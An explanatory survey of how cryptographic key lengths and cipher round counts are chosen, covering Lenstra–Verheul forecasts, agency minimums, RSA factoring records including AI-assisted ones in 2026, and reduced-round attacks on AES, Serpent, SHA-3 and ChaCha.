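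Lenstra and Verheul chose 1982 as the default because the US government adopted DES in 1977 with a review every five years, and they assumed that it was good enough for commercial use at least until the first review. They noted that some organisations could afford to break it, since Diffie had estimated in 1980 that a $50 million machine could find a key in two days. They also tell a story about Michael Wiener, who co-wrote the 1996 report. When he presented a design for a $1 million DES-breaking machine in 1993, someone at the conference offered him a similar machine that was five years old for 15 per cent less.

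Changing s changes the required key length considerably. A company that trusted DES until 1995 needs only 80 bits in 2026, while a user who distrusted it from its release in 1977 needs 94. The formula projects a judgement about DES to another year, but users have to make that judgement themselves.

### RSA keys, where attacks improve too

RSA needs a separate calculation because factoring methods improve along with computers. Lenstra and Verheul list 15 advances since the early 1970s, from new methods to faster ways of doing particular steps. They estimate that these advances had helped attackers about as much as faster hardware had. They therefore assume by default that the work needed to factor a number of a given size halves every 18 months, in addition to the gains from Moore's law.

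They assume no such progress against symmetric ciphers. They reason that people will stop using any cipher with a known shortcut, so the forecast only has to cover ciphers without one. Careful designers may do this, but many users kept MD5 and SHA-1 for years after cryptanalysts had broken them.

To convert effort into a key length, they use the formula for the cost of the number field sieve. Write L(k) for the cost of factoring a k-bit number, leaving out the correction term. Their reference point is a 512-bit number that researchers factored in August 1999 with less than 10^4 MIPS-years of work. If E is the out-of-reach effort for year y from the previous calculation, the RSA key length k must satisfy

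L(k)/L(512) ≥ (E/10^4) × 2^(12(y − 1999)/18).

The left side is how much harder the new number is to factor than the one from 1999. The right side multiplies an attacker's gain over the 1999 team from more computing power by the gain from better methods. For 2026, the first gain is about 7 × 10^11 and the second is 2^18, or about 262,000. Lenstra and Verheul's table gives a length of 2,236 bits. Without the second gain, the same formula gives about 1,530 bits, so roughly 700 bits of the recommended key allow for methods that nobody had yet discovered.

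Replacing the 1999 reference point with factorizations from 1988 and 1994 barely changed the table, which confirms that the assumed rate fitted the previous decade.

They were less sure how to compare costs. The most efficient DES-breaking machines use cheap custom chips, while factoring needs ordinary computers with a lot of memory. They estimated that if a basic PC costs $100, a unit of factoring work costs about 2,600 times as much as a unit of DES-breaking work. On that basis, an RSA key for 2026 needs only 1,792 bits. They advised readers to take the factor "with a large grain of salt", partly because it assumes nobody can build an efficient factoring machine.

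Lenstra and Verheul gave two key lengths for elliptic-curve systems for the year 2026: 170 bits if attacks do not improve, and 205 bits if they improve as fast as attacks on RSA. Readers could choose a length in between. Lenstra and Verheul left out quantum computers because it was unclear whether anyone could build one.

### What national agencies recommend now

National agencies publish minimum key lengths instead of a formula that users can adjust. Barker and Barker, in their draft for NIST, list 112 bits as the lowest level still acceptable for protecting US government data and no longer allow 80 bits for new encryption or signatures. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) aims for 120 bits. According to the change log in its *Kryptographische Verfahren* (2023), BSI adopted this level in 2017 for the period after 2022 and lengthened its recommended RSA keys to match.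 Giry (2020), in *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, lists the resulting BSI minimums for 2023 to 2026. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, revised its rules in March 2026. Its *Règles et recommandations concernant le choix et le dimensionnement des mécanismes cryptographiques* (2026) requires 128 bits for symmetric keys.

| Minimum length in bits | Symmetric key | RSA key | Elliptic-curve key |
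|---|---|---|---|
| Lenstra and Verheul, for 2026 | 90 | 2,236 | 170 or 205 |
| NIST | 112 | 2,048 | 224 |
| BSI | 128 | 3,000 | 250 |
| ANSSI | 128 | 2,048 until the end of 2030, then 3,072 | 250 |

The agencies differ less in practice than in the table. The only cipher at NIST's 112-bit level is Triple DES with three keys, and NIST has stopped allowing it for new encryption, so a US agency that encrypts data today also uses at least 128 bits. The 112-bit level is still used mainly for 2,048-bit RSA keys and for some hash functions and elliptic-curve systems. ANSSI rejects 112-bit symmetric keys, but until the end of 2030 it accepts 2,048-bit RSA keys, which NIST puts at the same level. Even for that period, ANSSI recommends 3,072-bit RSA keys.

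The average search times below show why the minimums are well above 90 bits. They assume an attacker who can test keys as fast as the Bitcoin network computed hashes in 2020, although Bitcoin's own chips can't test cipher keys.

| Key length | Average search time at 2^66 keys a second |
|---|---|
| 80 bits | 2.3 hours |
| 90 bits | 97 days |
| 100 bits | 270 years |
| 112 bits | 1.1 million years |
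| 128 bits | 73 billion years |

ANSSI similarly considers 80-bit keys within reach of present computers and calls any key not significantly longer than 100 bits risky. A 112-bit key is still far out of reach, but 20 doublings in computing speed would cut the search to about a year. At the pace of Moore's law, that would take 30 years. A 128-bit key would take another 16 doublings, or 24 years, to reach the same point.

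The agencies' exact choices of 112 and 128 bits, instead of, say, 105 and 120, come from the algorithms people already had rather than from these times. Triple DES provides about 112 bits of security, and AES has no key shorter than 128 bits. ANSSI says that the widespread use of AES favours keys of 128 bits or more. BSI's target of 120 bits still requires a 128-bit AES key and only allows slightly shorter RSA keys.

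The targets have not followed a smooth curve either. In its 2015 edition, BSI aimed for 100 bits for systems in use until the end of 2021, according to the GnuPG wiki's *BSI Guidelines*. The later target is 120 bits, and that 20-bit rise would take 26 years under the Lenstra–Verheul formula.

Cryptographers no longer need hardware forecasts to choose key lengths for symmetric ciphers. AES-128 takes little more computation than a hypothetical 90-bit cipher would, so there is little reason to use a shorter key. Forecasts still matter for choosing RSA key lengths, because longer keys make RSA slower, and for deciding when to retire RSA. Quantum computers now complicate that decision, and ANSSI recommends quantum-resistant systems for anything that will stay in use beyond the start of 2030.

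### How the forecasts held up

The forecasts of hardware costs were fairly accurate. Blaze and colleagues predicted that in ten years, $10,000 of programmable chips would find a DES key in less than a week. In 2006 researchers at the universities of Bochum and Kiel built such a machine, called COPACOBANA, for about that price. It took just under nine days on average to find a key.

Lenstra and Verheul made two checks by scaling Diffie's 1980 estimate forward by Moore's law. For 1993, this predicts that a $1 million machine would find a DES key in about six hours, while Wiener's design for that year would have taken three and a half. For 1998, it predicts that a $130,000 machine would take 4.6 hours, but the machine EFF built that year took 112 hours, 24 times as long. They attributed the gap to the project's small size, because doubling a budget of that size would have quadrupled the speed.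 The error is equivalent to less than 5 bits of key length, and it was on the safe side because the forecast overestimated the attacker's speed.

The Bitcoin network provides a rougher check over a longer period. For 2020 the formula gives an 86-bit key, and Lenstra and Verheul estimated that the equipment for a one-day attack would cost at least $555 million. At the network's 2020 speed, finding such a key would have taken about six days on average. If the miners' machines cost a few billion dollars, which is only a guess, a one-day attack would have cost more than ten billion, or about twenty times the forecast. After 38 years, the forecast was again off by 4 or 5 bits on the safe side.

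These errors are small partly because key length is counted in bits, so even a large mistake about money changes it by only a few bits. A mistake about the rate of progress has a larger effect because it compounds. The formula would give 104 bits for 2026 if computing power had doubled every 12 months since 1982, and 82 bits if it had doubled every 24 months. Lenstra and Verheul knew that many engineers expected Moore's law to end, some of them around 2012. They tied their default to the price of computing because prices might keep falling even if chips stopped improving.

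Several other inputs were guesses. Lenstra and Verheul had no direct evidence that attackers' budgets grow with the economy, but this assumption adds only 4.4 bits by 2026. The trusted year is a personal judgment and can easily change the result by 10 bits or more. The rate of progress in factoring has by far the largest effect on RSA, and they extrapolated it from about 25 years of research by a fairly small number of people.

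That rate now looks too fast. Around 2000, NIST proposed the RSA lengths that the first section gave for 128, 192 and 256 bits of security. Lenstra and Verheul warned that these would have to grow much faster if factoring kept improving at the same pace. About 25 years later, Barker and Barker's draft still lists the same lengths. On Lenstra and Verheul's scale, a 2,048-bit RSA key provided about 103 bits of security in 1999 and should provide about 85 today, but NIST still rates it at 112.

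An unchanged table could also mean that NIST has been slow to revise it. The draft mentions advances in factoring among the reasons to doubt that one number can describe the strength of different kinds of system. Record factorizations, examined in the next section, are more direct evidence.

### Why a smooth curve leaves out sudden advances

The RSA forecast assumes that mathematical progress, like faster hardware, makes attacks easier by the same factor every 18 months. This was a fair description of factoring between the 1970s and the 1990s, because many people made separate improvements and longer keys were enough to offset each one.

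Other systems failed all at once. Lenstra and Verheul mention the knapsack systems of the 1980s and a special class of elliptic curves, which three independent groups of researchers had recently shown to be easy to break. They accepted that "a single bright idea" could do the same to any popular system. They considered only systems for which people thought such a collapse unlikely, so the key lengths in their tables depend on that judgement, which cannot be tested with their formula.

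Adding a few bits to a key is a poor way to account for the risk of a complete mathematical break. Suppose that a system has a 5 per cent chance of such a break in the next 30 years. The extra bits will almost certainly be too few if the break happens and are unnecessary if it doesn't, so a key length based on an average of the two cases suits neither.

Lenstra and Verheul's longer elliptic-curve key, at 205 bits, would be enough if attacks improved steadily at the RSA rate. But the known general attacks on elliptic curves take exponential time, and people feared a method whose running time grows much more slowly with key length, like the number field sieve for factoring. If someone found an equally good method for elliptic curves, a 205-bit key would be about as weak as a 205-bit RSA key, which a laptop can break in seconds. Lenstra and Verheul wrote that any new insight of this kind "may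 prove to be fatal", but still offered the longer key for readers who wanted to be more careful.

ANSSI makes the same exclusion in its current rules. It uses Moore's law and similar assumptions to set minimums that should hold for at least 15 years, but says that no such analysis can allow for "catastrophic" events such as a practical attack on AES or an efficient way to factor large numbers. It plans to revise the rules every two to five years. Barker and Barker tell US agencies either to choose algorithms that should stay secure for a system's whole life or to make sure that they can easily replace them, and only replacement helps after a sudden break.

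## What record computations show about RSA

Forecasts of how long RSA keys must be depend on how fast factoring improves, which researchers can measure by factoring numbers shorter than those in use. The number in an RSA public key is the product of two secret primes. A computer can multiply primes of that size in a fraction of a second, so anyone can check a claimed record by multiplying the factors.

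In 1991, the company that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had founded to sell RSA published a list of products of two primes as a factoring challenge, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* MathWorld (2005) lists prizes of up to $200,000 for the numbers not yet factored. The contest ended in 2007, so the team that factored RSA-768 two years later missed a $50,000 prize, according to Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*. Researchers kept working through the list because each success shows how much computation it takes to factor a number of a known size. SciTechDaily quotes Nadia Heninger, a computer scientist who worked on two of the records, as saying that key-size recommendations need regular records to stay up to date.

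Cook points out in *New RSA number factored* that the names of RSA numbers are confusing because some are based on length in bits and others on length in decimal digits. RSA-250, with 250 digits (829 bits), is larger than RSA-768, which has 768 bits.

### RSA-129 and the 40 quadrillion years

The first challenge predates the list. In 1977 the inventors of RSA gave a 129-digit product and an encrypted message to Martin Gardner, who printed both in his *Scientific American* column with a $100 prize offer. Gardner reported Rivest's estimate that factoring a number of about this size would take 40 quadrillion years (4 × 10^16) with the best known algorithm and the fastest computers of the day.

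*Integer factorization records* reports that about 600 volunteers helped factor RSA-129 over eight months, from September 1993 to April 1994. Willamette University's *Factoring Challenge Conquered* reports that the decrypted message read "The magic words are squeamish ossifrage" and that the prize went to the Free Software Foundation.

Most of the error in Rivest's estimate came from the amount of work rather than the speed of computers. The volunteers used about 5,000 MIPS-years. The Cray-1, the fastest computer of 1977, was very roughly a hundred times as fast as the machine that defines the unit, so Rivest's figure corresponds to about 4 × 10^18 MIPS-years. His estimate was too long by a factor of about 6 × 10^16. If he assumed a machine like the Cray-1, extra computing power accounts for a factor of less than 100 and the smaller amount of work for the remaining 8 × 10^14. If he had a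 much slower machine in mind, computing power could account for a factor of several thousand, but the work would still account for a factor of trillions.

Later mathematics explains surprisingly little of the error in Rivest's estimate that factoring RSA-129 would take 40 quadrillion years. The inventors' paper on RSA, published in February 1978, gives a formula for the number of steps in an unpublished factoring method by Richard Schroeppel. For RSA-129, that works out to about 20,000 years on a computer that does a million steps a second. Whatever method Rivest used for his estimate, Schroeppel's already existed and would have cut the figure by a factor of about two trillion.

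The same calculation is now routine. *CUDA-MPQS* (2026), a paper on factoring software for graphics processors, lists earlier results for the quadratic sieve, the method the volunteers used. In one of them, factoring a number one digit longer than RSA-129 took 256 core-hours, or four hours on a server with 64 cores.

### The records since then

The quadratic sieve and its successor, the number field sieve, both look for two different squares that leave the same remainder when divided by n. As in the proof for Rabin's system, such a pair usually gives a factor of n. Both methods build the pair by combining many smaller results.

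For n = 1,649, dividing 41² by n leaves a remainder of 32, and dividing 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². Dividing 41 × 43 by n leaves 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder when divided by n. The difference between 114 and 80 is 34, which shares the factor 17 with 1,649.

The first stage, sieving, searches for remainders that split entirely into small primes. Thousands of separate computers can share this stage. The second stage solves a very large system of equations to find which remainders multiply to a square, and it needs machines with fast connections between them. RSA-250 took 2,450 core-years of sieving and 250 core-years of solving the equations (Schneier, 2020, *RSA-250 Factored*). The number field sieve is faster for large n because it works with smaller numbers, which split into small primes more often.

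*Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous website that tracks factoring records, gives the effort for the two latest entries in this table.

| Number | Date | Size in bits | Computing effort | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 | April 1994 | 426 | 5,000 MIPS-years | Quadratic sieve |
| RSA-155 | August 1999 | 512 | 8,000 MIPS-years | Number field sieve |
| RSA-768 | December 2009 | 768 | 2,000 core-years | Number field sieve |
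| RSA-250 | February 2020 | 829 | 2,700 core-years | Number field sieve |
| RSA-260 | 3 September 2026 | 862 | 13.5 GPU-years | Number field sieve |
| RSA-896 | 19 September 2026 | 896 | 30 GPU-years | Number field sieve |

The first two rows show how much a new algorithm can reduce the work of factoring. RSA-155 took 1.6 times as much work as RSA-129 with the number field sieve, but would have taken roughly a hundred times as much with the quadratic sieve.

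Progress after 1999 was slower, and the table can be used to test Lenstra and Verheul's assumption that better methods halve the work every 18 months. The cost formula for the number field sieve implies that RSA-250 is about 37,000 times as hard as RSA-155 and would have taken 3 × 10^8 MIPS-years if methods had not improved. The RSA-250 team used 2,700 core-years. If each core had been no faster than a 1999 PC, that would be 1.2 million MIPS-years, or 1/250 of what the formula predicts. Cores in 2020 were much faster, so better methods must have reduced the work by less than a factor of 250. Lenstra and Verheul's rate implies a factor of about 13,000 over the same period. This supports NIST's decision not to change its RSA key lengths.

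### What AI agents contributed in 2026

The RSA-250 record stood for six and a half years and was then broken twice in 16 days. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896. kjfriedo reports in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* that Lu used AI agents and graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once. Some early coverage supposed that he had tested random primes without using AI, which could never have worked because there are about 3 × 10^127 primes of the right length.

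*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two prime factors of RSA-896 and reports that Weis found them "with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. Claude's part was to adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). Weis then ran the software for ten days on otherwise idle GPUs, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). In November Lu factored RSA-270, which is one bit shorter than RSA-896.

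None of this involved a new factoring algorithm, and the use of GPUs was also an old idea. *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units* describes how academic researchers moved one step of the number field sieve to a gaming card, which could then assist several ordinary processors. The agents did the long, specialised work of adapting the software.

Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the RSA-250 team, told Scientific American that he expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation as RSA-250. That would be about 8,000 core-years, so each of Lu's GPUs did the work of about 600 processor cores.

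However, the records were not ahead of schedule relative to their difficulty. RSA-896 is nearly seven times as hard as RSA-250 according to the formula for factoring effort, while computing power at a fixed price would have grown twentyfold between the two records under Moore's law. The hardware had been available for some time, but few people had both the skill to adapt the software and a reason to spend months on it. Coding agents make that skill much easier to obtain. A key that was safe only because an attack would take too much expert labour is therefore less safe now, even though factoring is as hard as before.

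### From a record to a longer key

Researchers estimate the work needed to break a longer key by scaling up from a record computation, using a formula for how the work grows with key length, as Lenstra and Verheul did from RSA-155. By the website's figures, the number field sieve needs about 2^81.9 operations to factor an 896-bit number and 2^116.9 to factor a 2,048-bit one, which is about 3.5 × 10^10 times as many.

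| Key length in bits | Work compared with RSA-896 | Estimated GPU-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 30 times | 900 |
| 1,536 | 3 million times | 90 million |
| 2,048 | 35 billion times | 1 trillion |

The formula works well for numbers of similar size. It predicts that RSA-896 is about 2.6 times as hard as RSA-260, and the measured efforts differ by a factor of 2.2, although different people ran the two computations with different software. Nobody can check its prediction for 2,048-bit numbers. *Is RSA broken?* warns that the formula leaves out smaller terms and the limits that memory places on the second stage. Those limits become more severe for larger numbers, so a real attack would probably take more work than the table suggests.

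In the table, a 2,048-bit key is about 1.2 billion times as hard to factor as a 1,024-bit key, and other estimates are close. Lenstra's figure was at least two billion, and NIST's security levels for the two keys, 80 and 112 bits, differ by a factor of about four billion. The disagreement hardly matters for a 2,048-bit key, because a million GPUs would need a million years to factor one, and would still need a thousand years if that estimate were a thousand times too high.

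### Who can now break a 1,024-bit key

Ivezic reports that Weis considers 1,024-bit keys now vulnerable to many organisations that own data centres full of GPUs. The pace of the RSA-896 computation supports this view. At that pace, factoring a 1,024-bit key would take 300 days, or a month with ten times as many GPUs. If renting a GPU costs $2 an hour, the computation would cost about $16 million.

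A separate estimate from November 2026, by researchers at Google DeepMind, the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria, is that factoring a 1,024-bit number would take 500,000 to a million core-years, according to Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*. Scaling up from RSA-250 with the formula gives about 540,000, which is within that range.

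In 2010, the team that factored RSA-768 thought academics might well break a 1,024-bit key within ten years, and advised users to stop using such keys by about 2014. By 1 December 2026, nobody had published the factors of RSA-1024, the challenge number of that size. The forecast overestimated attackers, but users who followed the advice lost little.

An attacker who wants to break many keys may need much less computation for each. Antipov describes a second Google DeepMind paper, which proposes doing part of the work once and sharing it among many 1,024-bit numbers. The shared part would take about as much computation as factoring one key. Each further key would then take about a thirtieth as much, or about 30 GPU-years on the estimate above, the same as RSA-896. The saving is an estimate from a mathematical model, and nobody has implemented the method. Still, estimating the work per key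 from a single factorization could seriously understate the risk to a large collection of old keys.

An attacker can sometimes forge RSA signatures without factoring the key's modulus. Schneier (2026) reports in *Entries Tagged "RSA"* that in September 2026 researchers used a method from 2007 to forge signatures for a 1,024-bit key with 1,380 core-years of computing, without recovering the private key. The attack worked only on signatures without the usual formatting, and it requires the key's owner to first sign about four billion values chosen by the attacker.

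Two AI agents at Google DeepMind then repeated the attack in under four days, using 391 core-years of computation, according to Antipov. They wrote about 33,500 lines of code and ran 336 experiments, and most of the reduction in computation came from better-organised code. They used a simulated signing device, whereas the first team had attacked a real one. Even the first version took several hundred times less computation than factoring the number. Factoring records therefore give only an upper limit on the security of an RSA key, and its security may be well below that limit in a system that lets outsiders choose exactly what it signs.

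Kovacs (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure against both new methods. NIST has long barred US agencies from signing with 1,024-bit keys, but still lets them check old signatures. Anyone who factors such a key could forge a new signature and pass it off as an old one, unless some other record proves when the owner signed.

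### Secret capability and the next algorithm

A record shows what someone was able to do and willing to publish. An intelligence agency that could factor a 1,024-bit number would have little reason to announce it. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British agency GCHQ, invented essentially the same system as RSA in 1973, but the agency did not disclose this until 1997.

Public records are also set on general-purpose computers, but a wealthy attacker could build specialized ones. In 2003 Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer published a design for a sieving machine called TWIRL. They calculated that $10 million of these devices could do the sieving for a 1,024-bit key in less than a year. No one is publicly known to have built one. If the design works, some governments could have attacked 1,024-bit keys two decades before Weis's computation.

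Outsiders can tell little about whether someone has found a faster way to factor, as rumours in November 2026 showed. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, said he had heard from several sources that OpenAI or Anthropic might have found a fast way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers. According to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), a likely origin was six AI-generated papers from Google. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, explained that the papers prove the running time of the existing number field sieve without unproven assumptions but don't make it faster.

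The rumours continued anyway, and on 30 November the German security agency BSI said it was examining claims that someone had broken 2,048-bit RSA (Tangermann, 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*). *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a paper Anthropic published the same day concerned post-quantum systems and left RSA intact. The record computations published until then could not have settled whether the claims were true, because they measure only what the known factoring method can do.

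For the same reason, records can't be used to predict a new algorithm. The discrete logarithm problem, a close relative of factoring, is to find which power of one number equals another in a given number system. For one class of these systems, the best method since 1984 had the same kind of running time as the number field sieve. In 2012 a Japanese team set a record at 923 bits, using 252 processor cores for about five months. Then several mathematicians found much faster methods, and in April 2013 one group solved a 6,120-bit case with about a month's work on a single core. Anyone who had extrapolated from the 2012 record would have thought that case infeasible. Cryptographers had to abandon systems that relied on this class of problem, and longer keys were not a practical remedy. The new methods don't apply to RSA.

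## Choosing the number of rounds: competitions and attacks on weakened versions

Most symmetric ciphers and hash functions repeat a scrambling step that is weak on its own, rather than relying on a single mathematical problem as RSA does. Much of their security margin depends on the number of repetitions.

AES encrypts a 16-byte block in 10 rounds, or in 12 or 14 with the longer keys. Each round replaces every byte according to a fixed table, the S-box, then rearranges the bytes, mixes them in groups of four and combines the result with key material. If two blocks differ in one byte, they differ in four bytes after one round and in all 16 after two.

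Repeating rounds makes an attack harder because probabilities multiply. In differential cryptanalysis, the most common way to attack such designs, the attacker takes pairs of inputs with a chosen difference and looks for an output difference that appears too often. The AES S-box turns a given input difference into any particular output difference with probability at most 4/256, or 2^-6. Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, who designed the cipher, proved that a four-round pattern of differences must pass through at least 25 S-boxes, so its probability is at most 2^-150. An attacker would need about 2^150 pairs to see it, but only 2^127 pairs with the right difference exist.

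That proof covers one kind of attack. Analysts can break five and six rounds of AES by other methods, and nobody knows how to prove that a given number of rounds resists every attack, so designers add extra rounds. In their 1998 submission, Daemen and Rijmen described an attack on six rounds and specified ten rounds for the cipher.

### Counting the rounds that attacks reach

A full-strength cipher is usually too strong to attack, so researchers track their progress on weakened versions (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, *CryptanalysisBench*, 2026). The simplest measure of the security margin is the share of rounds that the best attack doesn't reach. If the best attack reaches seven rounds of ten, the margin is 30 per cent.

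The figure of 30 per cent understates how big an obstacle the three spare rounds are. By convention, an attack counts if it takes fewer steps than brute force, even if nobody could ever run it. The difficulty also rises very unevenly with each added round. Breaking five rounds of AES takes about 2^16 steps, six rounds about 2^40 and seven about 2^90.

Attacks on weakened versions of a cipher are mostly good news for the design. In *Too Much Crypto* (2020), the cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson calls them negative results presented as positive ones, because the analysts wanted to break the full cipher and managed only a weakened version. He considers a cipher with no published attacks the worst case, because probably nobody has tried very hard to break it.

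### The AES competition

In 1997 NIST invited cryptographers to submit replacements for DES and to attack each other's entries. Fifteen ciphers entered and five reached the final. The table compares the number of rounds in each finalist with the most rounds reached by any published attack as of October 2000, when NIST announced the winner.

| Finalist | Rounds specified | Rounds attacked | Share unbroken |
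|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 16 core rounds, plus 16 simpler ones | 11 core rounds | 31% of the core |
| RC6 | 20 | 15 | 25% |
| Rijndael, 128-bit key | 10 | 7 | 30% |
| Serpent | 32 | 9 | 72% |
| Twofish | 16 | 6 | 63% |

None of these attacks was practical. The attack on nine rounds of Serpent took around 2^252 steps, and the one on seven rounds of Rijndael needed the encryptions of nearly every possible block.

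*Cryptographic competitions* (Bernstein, 2024) reviews NIST's reasons for choosing Rijndael, which became AES. NIST's final report called security the most important factor in the evaluation, but it credited Serpent with a "high" security margin and Rijndael with an "adequate" one. NIST's only complaints about Serpent concerned performance.

Serpent's extra rounds were a large part of that problem. Eli Biham, one of its designers, reported that encrypting a block on a Pentium took 1,800 cycles with Serpent and 1,276 with Rijndael. He also proposed a minimum number of rounds for each cipher, 17 for Serpent and 8 for Rijndael. At those minimums, Serpent was slightly faster, taking 956 cycles to Rijndael's 1,021. Better software later cut the full ciphers to 800 cycles for Serpent and 320 for Rijndael, which made Rijndael faster even at Biham's minimums. Bernstein, however, reads the hardware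 data NIST collected as favouring Serpent with all 32 rounds.

The thinner margin NIST chose has been enough so far. But NIST made a mistake unrelated to the number of rounds when it accepted that S-box lookups were "not vulnerable to timing attacks", in which an attacker learns about the key from how long encryption takes. Bernstein notes that this mistake still causes security problems.

### Attacks on AES since 2000

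Aumasson's 2020 talk *Too Much Crypto* shows how the attacks on five and six rounds developed. The table adds the best figures since then for AES with a 128-bit key.

| Rounds | Steps in 2000 | Steps now | Could anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2^35 | 2^16 | Yes, almost instantly |
| 6 | 2^44 | 2^40 | Yes |
| 7 | 2^120 | 2^89 to 2^91 | No |
| 10 (full cipher) | No attack | 2^126 | No |

The attack on full AES-128 dates from 2011 and saves about two bits over brute force. It also needs 2^88 encrypted blocks, and Aumasson estimates that it would take more work in practice than trying every key. Apart from that attack, the record against AES-128 has stayed at seven rounds for 26 years, while the record against Serpent has risen from nine rounds to 12.

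The biggest scare came in 2009, with an attack on all 14 rounds of AES-256 that took about 2^99.5 steps. It works only if the attacker can obtain encryptions under four different keys that are related in a particular way, which a sensibly built system never allows. Bruce Schneier, who had co-designed Twofish, still thought the safety margin was much smaller than people had believed. He suggested 16, 20 and 28 rounds for 128-, 192- and 256-bit keys, but NIST did not change the standard.

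The newest result on seven rounds came from an AI model. Nasr and Carlini's *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* improves on a 2013 attack that took 2^99 steps. Both attacks exploit the fact that four rounds of AES don't scramble their input enough. If 256 blocks that differ only in one byte go through four rounds, taking the same byte from each result gives a sequence of 256 bytes. A random function could produce any of 2^2048 sequences, but AES can produce at most about 2^200, and later refinements cut the number that an attacker has to store much further. The attacker puts the possible sequences in a table, guesses the few key bytes needed to undo the three outer rounds, and rejects the guess if the resulting sequence isn't in the table.

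Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a way to compare sequences whose result doesn't depend on one of the nine guessed bytes, which cuts the number of guesses by a factor of 256. The comparison takes more work, but the model found shortcuts for that too, so the attack is 200 to 800 times as fast as before.

The attack still needs the target to encrypt 2^105 blocks of the attacker's choosing. A device encrypting ten billion blocks a second would take about 130 trillion years. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), calls the speedup modest and points out that it comes from an on-paper analysis and might shrink once someone works out every detail. Nasr and Carlini couldn't run the real attack, but they timed its main steps and tested the method end to end on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key.

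Two other results from the same project improved more on earlier attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, an internationally standardised cipher for low-power devices. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 steps. The new one needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts and takes under an hour on a desktop computer. Claude also found a practical attack on six rounds of Serpent, where published attacks had needed more than 2^70 pairs and 2^90 decryptions. Neither attack threatens the full cipher, but each makes it practical to break a weakened version that had been safe in practice, and for LEA this took a single advance.

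### SHA-3, SHA-2 and ChaCha

NIST ran a second competition from 2008 to 2012 to find a new hash function, after attacks on older ones. It considered 51 designs and chose Keccak, which became SHA-3. Keccak's designers had submitted it with 18 rounds. Other researchers then found a way to distinguish 18 rounds of its inner step from a random function, using sets of inputs whose outputs add up to zero. According to Aumasson, this would take around 2^1000 steps, far more than is physically possible. The designers still raised the number of rounds to 24. Aumasson thinks this was probably justified at the time, since nobody knew what such attacks might lead to and a rival could have used the result against them.

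Researchers have produced actual collisions for five rounds of SHA-3, which leaves 79 per cent of its rounds unbroken. The collision for the 256-bit version took 20 days of computing on graphics processors. SHA-2, the older family that includes SHA-256, has a thinner margin. In 2024 Yingxin Li and colleagues published a collision for 31 of SHA-256's 64 steps, four years after Aumasson wrote that cryptanalysts seemed to have given up looking for SHA-256 collisions. The previous practical record, from 2013, was 28 steps.

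ChaCha is a cipher by Bernstein that encrypts much of the world's web traffic, with 20 rounds and a 256-bit key. Five rounds fall to an attack of 2^16 steps. Seven rounds have been the main target since 2008, and the estimated cost of breaking them has gone like this:

| Year | Steps to break 7 of ChaCha's 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 2^248 |
| 2016 | 2^238 |
| 2025 | 2^148 |

The 2025 attack also needs about 2^128 pieces of data, so nobody will ever run it. Another attack reaches seven and a half rounds but takes more work. The margin in rounds has barely changed in 17 years, while the work needed to attack seven rounds has fallen by a factor of about 2^100, with nearly all of that drop since 2016.

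### The argument for fewer rounds

Aumasson thinks most of these designs have far more rounds than they need. Designers who enter a competition are afraid of an embarrassing break, so they start with a high number. If the design wins, that number goes into a standard, and almost nobody revisits it however the attacks turn out. The margins therefore reflect how nervous each designer was. AES-128 has three rounds beyond the furthest attack, and ChaCha has about 13.

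He proposes choosing the number of rounds again, based on two decades of analysis. He wants enough rounds to be confident that no attack will ever get down to about 2^100 steps. He would call a cipher "wounded" at that point and "broken" at about 2^80.

| Design | Rounds now | Proposed | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 9 | 1.1× |
| AES-192 | 12 | 10 | 1.2× |
| AES-256 | 14 | 11 | 1.3× |
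| BLAKE2b (hash function) | 12 | 8 | 1.5× |
| BLAKE2s (hash function) | 10 | 7 | 1.4× |
| ChaCha | 20 | 8 | 2.5× |
| SHA-3 | 24 | 10 | 2.4× |

Aumasson's numbers leave out some of the attacks that academics count. He proposes eight rounds for BLAKE2b, although analysts can distinguish eight and a half rounds of its inner function from a random function in 2^474 steps. He sees no difference in security between 2^200 steps and 2^256, because both are impossible. An attacker with the resources for 2^100 steps would have easier ways in, through software flaws or people. When he revised the paper in July 2026, he had 25 years of attacks to review, and he still holds that fewer rounds would be enough.

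One of Aumasson's examples greatly overstates how long an attack would take. The 2020 version describes a hypothetical attack on AES-128 that takes 2^100 steps, run on ten billion processor cores that each try ten billion keys a second. Aumasson writes that even a one-in-a-million chance of success would take more than twelve thousand years. At that speed it would take about twelve thousand seconds, or a little over three hours, and the complete attack would take about 400 years. Nobody owns ten billion such cores, so the cipher would still be safe for now, but with a much smaller margin than he claims.

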